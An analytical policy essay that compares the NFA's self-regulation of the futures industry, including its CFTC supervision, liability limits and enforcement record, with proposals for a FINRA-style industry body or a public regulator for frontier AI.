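The CFTC can also suspend the NFA's registration for up to a year, or revoke it, if the association breaks the law or fails to enforce its own rules. The agency can remove an NFA officer or director who has willfully failed to enforce the rules or willfully abused their authority. All of these steps require notice and a chance for a hearing.

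Tarbert calls suspension or revocation of registration "the ultimate sanction", but the CFTC would find it very hard to use. The CFTC's membership rules apply only while a suitable association exists, and the NFA is the only one. Revoking its registration would end compulsory membership and leave the CFTC to supervise more than 2,800 firms by itself. An association can also withdraw voluntarily, on whatever notice the CFTC considers reasonable, which would create the same problem. Removing a director is a more credible threat because the NFA could keep operating. But the CFTC would have to prove that the director acted willfully, which is difficult because a board can be slow or timid without anyone deliberately refusing to enforce a rule.

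Neither Tarbert nor Sexton gives a count of how often the CFTC has abrogated an NFA rule, removed a director or expelled a member on its own authority. The CFTC has evidently never revoked the NFA's registration. Even if the CFTC rarely uses these powers, they may still have an effect, since the NFA may change course as soon as the CFTC objects in private. But without a count, or at least some examples, the strongest powers are evidence of what Congress intended more than of how the CFTC behaves. Section 17 requires the CFTC to report to Congress each year on how effective any futures association has been, so its annual reports are the natural place to look for a count.

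### Routine supervision and its cost

Most supervision is routine. The CFTC conducts rule enforcement reviews to check whether the NFA is enforcing its own rules. Sexton calls these reviews frequent and describes regular meetings with commissioners and staff about investigations, examinations and planned rules. The CFTC may also look directly at the NFA's information systems. The SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the NFA, signed in May 2026, takes this arrangement into account.

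The NFA pays for the reviews. The CFTC's *Fees for Reviews of the Rule Enforcement Programs of Designated Contract Markets* (2025) set the NFA's 2023 fee at $606,059, the average yearly cost of overseeing it in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. The CFTC didn't publish this fee until December 2025, with payment due the following February, and blamed its previous leadership for the delay. The previous year's fee was $610,524, according to the Federal Register (2023).

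These are small sums for supervising a body with more than 500 employees. In fiscal 2022 the CFTC spent $527,428 on overseeing the NFA, a figure it calculates from staff salaries plus overhead. Overhead was 172 percent of salaries, which implies about $194,000 in pay, perhaps enough for one or two people. The figure may leave out much of the informal contact that Sexton describes. But the CFTC acknowledges that it doesn't review every SRO every year, so "frequent" seems overstated.

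The fee goes to the Treasury and Congress decides how much the CFTC can spend, so charging the NFA more would not by itself give the CFTC another examiner. Similarly, a levy on AI developers could pay for a private audit body while its government supervisor remained short of staff, unless the law let the supervisor keep part of the money.

### Suing the NFA

Customers who think the NFA failed them can win compensation only in limited circumstances. Under another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, in force since January 1983, a futures association can be liable if it fails to enforce a rule that the law requires it to have, or if it breaks the law while enforcing one. The customer must sue in federal court within two years and prove that the NFA acted in bad faith and that its conduct caused the loss. The customer can recover only actual losses, and the Act offers no other remedy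 against the NFA for such a failure. Officers, directors and employees are personally liable only if they willfully contributed to the failure, and the customer must prove that they too acted in bad faith.

A customer might lose $50,000 when a broker collapses, then learn that NFA examiners had accepted forged bank statements. If the examiners were only careless, the customer gets nothing from the NFA under this law. The customer would need evidence of something worse, such as an official who knew about the forgery and protected the broker. The high bar is justified because otherwise every broker failure would lead to a lawsuit against the NFA, and members would pay the damages through their dues. But customers can't use the courts to punish careless examinations, so it is mostly up to the CFTC to keep the NFA careful.

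## The case for a supervised industry body for frontier AI

Mark Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), which he published in April while a student at Harvard Law School. Google took up the idea in a June white paper that links to the article, and Hassabis drew attention to the idea in July. Thomas wants the body to deal only with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that becomes dangerous by acting on its own. It would not deal with copyright or lost jobs.

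### Four problems for any regulator

Thomas first argues that competition discourages safety testing. A company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers, and it may then lose the investors who would have funded its next model. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. The companies can't simply agree to be more careful, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

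Sexton's argument for compulsory membership was about the worst firms. Thomas adds that even a well-meaning firm can't be careful alone without falling behind its competitors. If membership were compulsory and a rule required six weeks of testing, a careful developer would lose no ground to one that would have preferred two weeks. The statute would exempt this kind of coordination from antitrust law.

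A regulator also needs to understand training data, training methods and safety tests, but much of that knowledge is either a trade secret or know-how that only insiders have. The people who could interpret it earn far more than the government pays. Thomas later said that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A private body funded by the industry could pay that much, and developers could lend it staff to help draft audit rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adds that the body's employees could hold security clearances and so use classified information about threats.

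The third difficulty is speed. Rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and Thomas expects the gap to widen. FINRA has two tracks for changing its rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A full rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval, and is often completed within a few months. Thomas would put updates to safety tests on the fast track. The NFA's ten-day provision serves a similar purpose.

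Finally, some of the harms could be irreversible. A court can award damages only after a disaster, and if the disaster is large enough the company could never pay them, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain it. Thomas therefore wants checks before release. In his example, a developer whose new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must run further tests and submit the results. If the results are bad, the developer must fix the model or withhold it. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the developer.

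Agency approval gives these private decisions the force of law. If the industry body does nothing, the agency can act in its place. In the same example, the agency could sue to suspend the model.

### Why not simply create an agency?

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that Congress has repeatedly let SROs pay $1 million salaries, charge the industry for their budgets and skip the usual rule-making procedures, in fields including finance, the electricity grid and horse racing. The paper concedes that Congress could in theory give all of these advantages to an ordinary agency that regulates the industry directly, but says Congress has never done so.

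Thomas also argues that a private board is now the better protection against political pressure. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the party in power. The president cannot dismiss a nonprofit's board. Thomas would give its members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The NFA's founders did not need this argument, because in 1974 Congress could still expect a commission like the CFTC to be somewhat independent of the White House.

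The case for an SRO is also political. Companies want a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Thomas thinks they can't get one without the votes of people worried about safety, who in turn can't pass enforceable rules over the industry's opposition. An SRO offers something to both groups. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, makes a conservative version of the case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, and without federal action, a national company has to keep up with such changes in every state.

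Thomas finds that rival proposals come to resemble an SRO once their supporters fill in the details. Under "regulatory markets", for example, a government-organized expert group would license private auditors, and developers would need an auditor's approval to deploy a model. The group would have to run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results were valid. Thomas concludes that a single body might as well do the testing, to avoid duplicating the work.

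### Four designs

Thomas changed several parts of his design between April and July. At first he wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency and recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organization (SRO). The Forum was an industry group that every major US developer except xAI had joined. Each member firm would have had a board seat, and the developers would have paid fees.

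In Thomas's July version, membership is compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market had reached that threshold. Because the amount of computation used in training indicates little about what a model can do, the supervisor would later replace the threshold with a test of capability. The supervisor could also designate for membership a company that had clearly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold.

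Member firms would now elect the industry directors instead of each holding a seat, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. Thomas wants independent directors with judgment and political sense, closer to activist investors than to eminent academics. A part of CAISI, separated from the standards institute that houses CAISI, would supervise the body.

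The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, enough to pay 150 engineers $1 million each and leave half for running tests. Thomas doesn't explain how the levy would apply to a developer that runs its own data centers, as Google does.

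Examiners would review a developer's whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models used only inside the company would also have to pass safety tests. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. The SRO could also require a license for those who sign off on tests, so that a safety officer who refused to sign would belong to a profession outside the company.

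In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis focuses mostly on testing. His proposed Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from. Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests, covering cyber and biological risks and signs of deception.

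At first, the body would develop its tests in consultation with the companies. Later, it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Hassabis also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. The NFA does nothing similar. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

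Google owns Hassabis's company, but its proposal is less strict than his. Google calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) and would give it a board of independent directors and industry representatives, but does not specify the proportions. It accepts 10²⁶ operations only as a temporary threshold, until the FARO or the government's standards institute develops a measure of capability.

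Until technical standards exist, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Google calls these audits "procedural". The auditor would see a predefined set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the report became final. The report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in the post announcing the paper.

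Much less is known about the plan that Bessent helped develop. It would place the regulator under the SEC and give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the draft executive order that stalled in August concerned a public-private organization to supervise model releases.

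### Starting without a statute

The statute authorizing the NFA came before the body itself, but several supporters of an AI body would let the industry begin before Congress legislates. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article published by George Washington University Law School, gives the fullest argument for this. Congress is slow and divided, recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and federal AI policy changes with each president. The article therefore predicts that much of AI regulation in the near term will be self-regulation by the industry, whether or not that is ideal.

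The proposed organizations could write enforceable rulebooks, audit members and punish violations by withdrawing membership, a certificate or access to a market. The government could help by tying its purchases to the organizations' benchmarks. Congress could later turn the rules into law and override conflicting state laws. The main legal limit is antitrust law, because an agreement among competitors to exclude a company that breaks their rules can look like a cartel.

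Thomas proposes a way around that limit. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. These developers would draft testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. Companies that joined early would have more say over norms that might later become binding. Thomas still considers a statute essential, because nothing else could make membership compulsory and the rules binding on everyone.

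The NFA's history gives this approach some support. Pool operators joined before any CFTC rule required them to, because they wanted to keep their access to brokers. But a CFTC rule already required those brokers to join. A voluntary AI body would similarly need to bind some company that developers can't do without, such as a cloud provider or a large customer.

The companies have since begun work on a similar body. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was modeled on FINRA, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight.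 The White House accord also commits its signers to meet regularly to establish safety standards, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Some people who see the practical appeal of a voluntary start still worry about it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

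### The designs beside the NFA

The Bessent plan is missing from this comparison because too few of its details are public.

| | NFA | Thomas (July) | Hassabis | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Most registered futures firms, by federal rule | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, by statute | Volunteers at first; passing the tests later becomes a condition of US release | Developers of frontier models |
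| Who sets the boundary | Congress and the CFTC | The supervising agency | The body itself | The body or the government's standards institute |
| Board | 14 industry, 8 public | Independent majority of two or three | Independent majority | Mixed, balance not stated |
| Who pays | Members' dues and a fee on trades | A levy on computing providers | Mostly industry | Industry |
| Who examines | Mainly NFA staff | The body's staff | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside auditors hired by developers |
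| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion by the NFA | Suspension of a model or a large fine, by the supervisor | No US release, once the tests are compulsory | None described |

Thomas's plan is the closest to the NFA, even though he modeled it on FINRA. Like the NFA, his body would have compulsory membership, examiners on staff and a federal supervisor that can also bring its own cases. His licensed safety officers resemble the individuals whom the NFA registers alongside their firms, and his levy on computing would work like the NFA's fee on trades.

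Thomas's proposal departs most clearly from the NFA in its rules for choosing the board. At the NFA, the industry majority could choose every public representative by itself. Thomas would require each independent candidate to win separate majorities of the industry directors and the sitting independents. FINRA's board, by his count, has 12 public and 10 industry governors. On a board like that, five industry governors could block a candidate, but all ten could not elect one without a majority of the independents. The supervisor could also veto any candidate who won both votes, a power no government official has at the NFA.

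Thomas would also give the supervisor more control over rules than the CFTC, which can order changes on only a few subjects. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and write one itself if the response was inadequate. Without these powers, he argues, the industry's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

An NFA rule can take effect without CFTC approval, but Thomas's July plan requires the supervisor to approve every new rule. He does not mention April's fast track for minor changes. If he has dropped it, he has lost part of his answer to the problem of speed.

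Thomas is more cautious than the NFA's founders about letting a private body punish its members. An NFA expulsion normally takes effect before the CFTC hears an appeal. Thomas would let the industry body impose extra testing and closer monitoring, but only the supervisor could impose the heaviest penalties. Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, similarly wants federal review of serious sanctions before they take effect. Both have constitutional reasons for this caution.

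Google's proposal differs most from the NFA on examination, because its auditors would at first work under contract to the developers they audit, as under the White House accord. The proposal also includes no public record of the auditors' findings, whereas the NFA publishes its disciplinary actions.

The NFA's board includes pool operators, who are customers of the brokers. Unlike the other designs, the Bessent plan could similarly bring customers' interests into an AI body by giving Wall Street a role, since banks buy AI models and fear attacks by people using them.

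### Replies to the charge of capture

Advocates expect critics to object that the companies would end up controlling their own regulator. Thomas's broadest reply is that every form of regulation faces this risk, including the present one. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and an SRO would move some of this influence into a formal process that includes the government and the public.

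Thomas also points to reforms that followed scandals in finance. After the "odd-eighths" affair of 1994, the SEC required more diverse boards at SROs, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. A new body could start with these reforms in place. He says the SEC has compared SROs with the alternatives and consistently found that their advantages outweigh the danger of capture.

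An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power and calls for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to step in. But he thinks the small membership would also help, because the public and the agency could watch a handful of AI companies closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. He is less worried that the large developers would write rules to keep out newcomers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance would add little to that.

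Rivalry between members is supposed to help get the rules enforced. A given rule burdens some developers more than others, so Thomas expects at least one member will always gain from its enforcement. If the members were lenient with one another anyway, the supervisor could bring its own case or punish the SRO for neglecting its duty.

Thomas and Hoefer agree that members should not decide who has to join, since they could set the criteria to suit themselves. Hoefer also proposes in the Washington Examiner that any compulsory system end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. By then, the body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers.

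## The case for a public regulator or independent auditors instead

The three main bills before Congress would all put a government regulator in charge, and so would many critics of a FINRA for AI. Other critics would leave most of the checking to private auditors that the developers don't govern. Both groups object that the firms the NFA regulates fill most of the seats on the board that writes the rules and runs the examinations.

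### Rules written by government

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, wants public control. Steele, a senior fellow there, worries that alarm about AI will lead to a system that favors a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. According to the institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026), Steele would accept self-regulation only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". In *Fear Itself* (2026), the institute's president, Wilkins, wants workers and civil society to take part in oversight, but the NFA reserves no seats for either. Some conservatives also object to private regulators. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument that FINRA and similar bodies should be abolished because they exercise powers that belong in government.

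Securities history gives these critics some support. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how gaps in self-regulation led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules, write its own rules and enforce the law directly. A critic could fairly ask why AI regulation should start with the weaker arrangement. But this history counts mainly against designs with a weak supervisor, because Thomas's proposed supervisor would have similar powers from the start.

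Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) calls for a new expert agency. "Regulatory debt" is their term for the problems that build up when a government stretches laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. Putting AI developers under the SEC looks like an example. Thomas replies that a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

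Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a more detailed public system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for certain dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The dangers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and loss of human control. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update those standards on a fixed schedule.

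Developers could advise on the standards but not write them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. The NFA turns the industry's best practices into rules, whereas the regulator ARI proposes would treat them as evidence of what is feasible and could demand more.

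ARI also separates compliance from adequacy. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in more than 5 percent of tests. A compliance examiner checks that the developer ran the tests and kept its promise, while an adequacy examiner asks whether 5 percent is too high. Private verifiers might eventually do much of the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy. In the futures industry, the NFA's board judges adequacy first, and the CFTC has limited grounds for rejecting the board's judgment.

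Government staff would conduct every examination at first. Some would test models, while others would watch each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If enough capable private verifiers emerged, each developer would choose one for each type of danger, and the government would keep examining alongside it. Later, the government could assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners. It would still do some examinations itself, so its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work.

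ARI gives an industry body no role beyond this. The verifiers would be contractors who could not write or interpret standards or impose penalties. They would also face more legal risk than the NFA, which customers can sue successfully only if it acted in bad faith. ARI might protect verifiers from some lawsuits while the government also examined the developers, but it would reduce that protection once the public relied mainly on the verifiers.

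### Anthropic's aviation model

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and suggests regulating them as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. He writes that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). However, aviation regulation is only partly public, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. This practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

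Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is more tentative than the essay. It would require large developers to bring in at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

Anthropic offers several options for blocking a model. Under one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require the agency to go to court to impose any remedy.

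Limits like these would protect developers from arbitrary orders. Days after the paper appeared, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's own models. But if the agency can't act on its own judgment, it depends on the evaluators, much as the CFTC depends on the NFA's examiners. The agency could do nothing if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly judged a model safe and the developer agreed.

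An industry body would have little to do under this plan. Developers might pay into a common fund for evaluators and would warn one another about attempts to copy their models. They would have no collective power to write rules or punish violations. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace the private ones.

### Pay, speed and political control

Defenders of an industry body doubt that the government could do the auditing. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas doubts that Congress would ever allow civil service salaries high enough to hire good AI engineers.

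ARI proposes giving the examiners dedicated funding and perhaps the special pay rules of a national laboratory. It thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't keep up with the volume of examinations as developers and models multiply, so it leaves room for private verifiers.

The pay argument is also a problem for Thomas's own design, because the supervising agency would need staff on government salaries who could judge whether the industry body's tests were any good. If the government can't hire good engineers, an industry body might be better staffed than a public regulator, but it would have almost no effective supervision.

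Defenders also say that federal rule-making is too slow for AI. ARI's fixed cycle for updating standards is open to this criticism, although the plan includes emergency orders. Senior officials could halt a developer's work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days of a major change. Thomas's July plan would probably still produce rules faster, even with a supervisor approving each one.

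The president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, which makes political control a harder objection for supporters of a public regulator to answer. ARI and Anthropic rely on statutory limits and the courts to restrain officials. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) wants to avoid a regulator controlled by the White House. He notes that AI companies already have internal safety systems and says they need independent standards and audits.

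### Auditors that developers do not govern

Before the FINRA debate, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed in *Regulatory Markets* that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements quickly, but that if industry writes the requirements, private companies make value judgments that belong to the public. Under their plan, elected governments would choose the outcomes, and competing private regulators would work out how to achieve them.

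Suppose a government allowed driverless cars to cause no more than one death per 100 million miles. One private regulator might require extra sensors, while another might keep the cars off the road in bad weather. The government could count the deaths and revoke the license of any regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit.

The best argument for a market of licensed regulators over a single body is probably that the government could close a bad regulator and send its clients to the others. The CFTC can't make that threat against the NFA, because no other association could take over its work.

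It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a government can't wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. The government would have to test models itself, which is why Thomas prefers a single body.

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. In an early version of the bill, the state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a reason to seek it because it would give them a defense if someone sued over an injury their model had caused.

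A critic of this kind of incentive argued in The Dispatch that developers have most reason to seek certification when they can't predict how courts will apply liability law. On this argument, the scheme depends on the law staying uncertain. ARI and Anthropic both say that complying with their proposed rules should not protect a developer from liability.

Defenders of the NFA model can also object that an auditor depends on the company that chooses it, whereas a futures firm can't replace the NFA. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy use that example in their Council on Foreign Relations article, but they also apply it to industry-funded bodies like FINRA.

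ARI proposes sending all examination fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating verifiers, and limiting how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. It would also restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

These measures would give auditors much of the protection that the NFA gets from its levy, without putting developers on a governing board. But auditors of frontier AI would have very few potential clients. If six developers paid equal fees, an auditor that worked for all six would get about 17 percent of its revenue from each. Losing one client would be a serious loss, and a cap on the share of revenue from any one developer could not be set much below 17 percent. Having the government assign auditors more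 often would also make the system less like a market.

ARI and Anthropic both acknowledge that a mature market for these evaluators does not exist yet. The White House accord nevertheless relies on one.

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) argues that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". It adds that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. OpenAI would build on CAISI by having Congress make it permanent and give it more money and freer hiring rules. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official.

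Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. NFA rules can similarly take effect when the CFTC runs out of time to review them, but a missed deadline at CAISI could allow an untested model to be released to the public.

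Each large developer would also hire a private auditor every year to check whether it had followed its safety framework. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess other matters, including security, models used only inside the company, and how much AI was speeding up AI development. As a group, developers would get only legal certainty that they could share threat information, test methods and lessons from incidents, not an industry body with power over its members.

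*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for explaining in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or build the assessment organizations. The whole system depends on those missing details.

Thomas agrees with OpenAI that CAISI has the expertise to build on, but he would make part of CAISI the supervisor of an industry body. OpenAI may have moved closer to his position. Stan reported that by September OpenAI was planning an industry authority with Anthropic and Google, so the June papers no longer reliably show what OpenAI or Anthropic would accept.

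### The Council on Foreign Relations conditions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could be reasonable and that the choice of institution was never the hard part. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the government's standards institute. They set six conditions:

- Separate organizations, with separate funding, should write the safety specifications, build the testing tools and evaluate the models. AI companies could pay for the shared tools but not for the specifications.
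- Developers should promise funding and access to their models in the same multiyear agreement, including models they use only internally, so they can't quietly withdraw either one.
- A small group with security clearances should use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government should not write them. From the first day, rules should settle which findings are public, confidential or classified.
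- Evaluation should become a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that people don't treat it as a stepping stone to a job at a developer.
- The body should certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and admit that its early findings are provisional.
- Allied governments and public interest groups should have seats, with protected funding for work on harms such as loss of privacy.

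The NFA would fail on funding and separation because the industry funds it and it both writes the rules and examines the firms. FINRA's board has a public majority, but that does not fully satisfy the authors either. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members develop new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. They would give the evaluations to organizations with a record of public service, such as RAND, a research institute experienced in classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

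Thomas's levy on computing providers is a partial answer. It would dilute any one developer's influence over the budget and avoid unstable funding from Congress. But some of the money would still come from AI companies, which the paper rules out for safety specifications without saying who would provide neutral funding instead. Splitting up the work would also lose an advantage of the NFA, whose staff can start drafting a rule themselves when they see a problem during examinations.

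The paper predicts that allies will be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body set international standards. Those allies might be no happier with a public regulator that answers to the US president.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether private companies should ever write binding rules. Much of the rest depends on factual questions:

- Can the government hire and keep enough capable examiners?
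- Do examiners paid by an industry catch serious wrongdoing that a firm is trying to hide, and do they catch it sooner than government examiners would?
- Will a body that developers help govern punish its largest members? The NFA's campaign against boiler rooms, which were never among its largest members, can't settle this.
- Would rivalry make a handful of developers police one another, as Thomas expects, or would they find it easier to be lenient together?
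- Can private auditors stay strict with so few clients, even if they draw their fees from a common fund and the government assigns their work?
- Can anyone reliably measure whether a safeguard is adequate? If not, all the proposed examiners can check whether a developer kept its promises, but none can show that the promises were good enough.
- Does political pressure distort a public regulator's decisions more than industry influence distorts a private body's?
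- Will a government supervisor overrule a lenient industry body when it relies on that body for most of its information?

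## What the NFA has caught and what it has missed

The NFA's record offers some evidence on whether examiners paid by an industry can catch a firm that is hiding something. Its worst failure, which is well documented, was at the futures broker Peregrine Financial Group. From the early 1990s until July 2012, the firm's owner stole customers' money and covered the theft with forged bank records, which NFA examiners accepted. The NFA has also had successes, mostly against firms on the edge of the industry, and it does a great deal of routine work.

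### Examinations and penalties

Tarbert breaks down the NFA's 4,340 examinations from 2015 to 2020 by type of firm. About 1,500 were of trading advisors, 1,300 of pool operators and 1,100 of introducing brokers. Only 150 were of futures commission merchants, the brokers that hold customers' money. CME carried out another 259 examinations of these merchants.

Tarbert lists 61 registered futures commission merchants, so the two bodies together examined each one about once a year. The other types of firm averaged roughly one examination every five years. The NFA chooses which firms to examine based on risk, so it must have examined some of them much more often.

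The disciplinary figures for fiscal 2019 come from FindKnowDo's *NFA Highlights FY19 Initiatives and Enforcement Activities*, and those for fiscal 2017 and 2018 come from the NFA's annual reviews. The fines are the amounts collected in 2017 and 2018, but the amount imposed in 2019.

| Fiscal year | Complaints | Firms and people charged | Decisions | Expulsions | Suspensions | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
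| 2017 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 15 | 3 | Nearly $700,000 |
| 2018 | 17 | 27 | 16 | 6 | 5 | Nearly $550,000 |
| 2019 | 20 | 37 | 18 | 5 | 6 | Almost $1.7 million |

That is about one complaint for every forty examinations. This could mean that most members follow the rules, that staff get most problems fixed without a formal case, or that the committee that brings charges is too lenient. The NFA's 2025 review reports calls, emails and restitution but no totals for complaints, expulsions or fines, so an outsider can't easily tell whether enforcement has become tougher since 2019.

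The amount the NFA returns to customers varies widely from year to year. It distributed about $9 million to some 60 investors in fiscal 2019 and about $640,000 in fiscal 2025. In another year it returned more than $14 million to 700 investors, according to Reg Compliance Watch's *NFA's annual review*. A few large cases probably explain most of the difference, which makes restitution a poor measure of how well examiners are doing.

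The emergency actions are better evidence that the NFA finds fraud. Roth (2012), then the NFA's president, told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* that the NFA took eight to ten of these actions a year, most of them after it had detected some kind of fraud. Many of the cases were Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and a few involved well over $100 million. In several, NFA staff had spotted forged bank documents, so the organization already knew about this kind of fraud when its examiners missed Peregrine's forgeries.

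### Boiler rooms and currency dealers

Sexton presents the end of the large boiler rooms of the 1990s as a joint success for the NFA and the CFTC. As broader evidence that they fight fraud well, he says that customer complaints, arbitrations and compensation claims brought to the CFTC remain near all-time lows. But he doesn't say how many boiler rooms closed or how much customers had lost to them. Complaints also measure only the harm that customers notice, and investigators later found that no customer had complained about the theft at Peregrine.

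The currency dealers of the early 2000s are a stronger case for the NFA. Congress had allowed dealers to trade currency off-exchange with the public only if they were regulated entities, such as futures commission merchants. Dozens of dealers that did not intend to do ordinary futures business therefore registered as futures commission merchants, which brought them into the NFA.

The CFTC lost fraud cases against several of these dealers because federal appeals courts saw the contracts as "rolling spot" transactions rather than futures. In a rolling spot transaction, the dealer keeps renewing a trade that is due for delivery within two days. One reason for the courts' view was that these customers, unlike customers on a futures exchange, had no guaranteed right to close out a position with an opposite trade.

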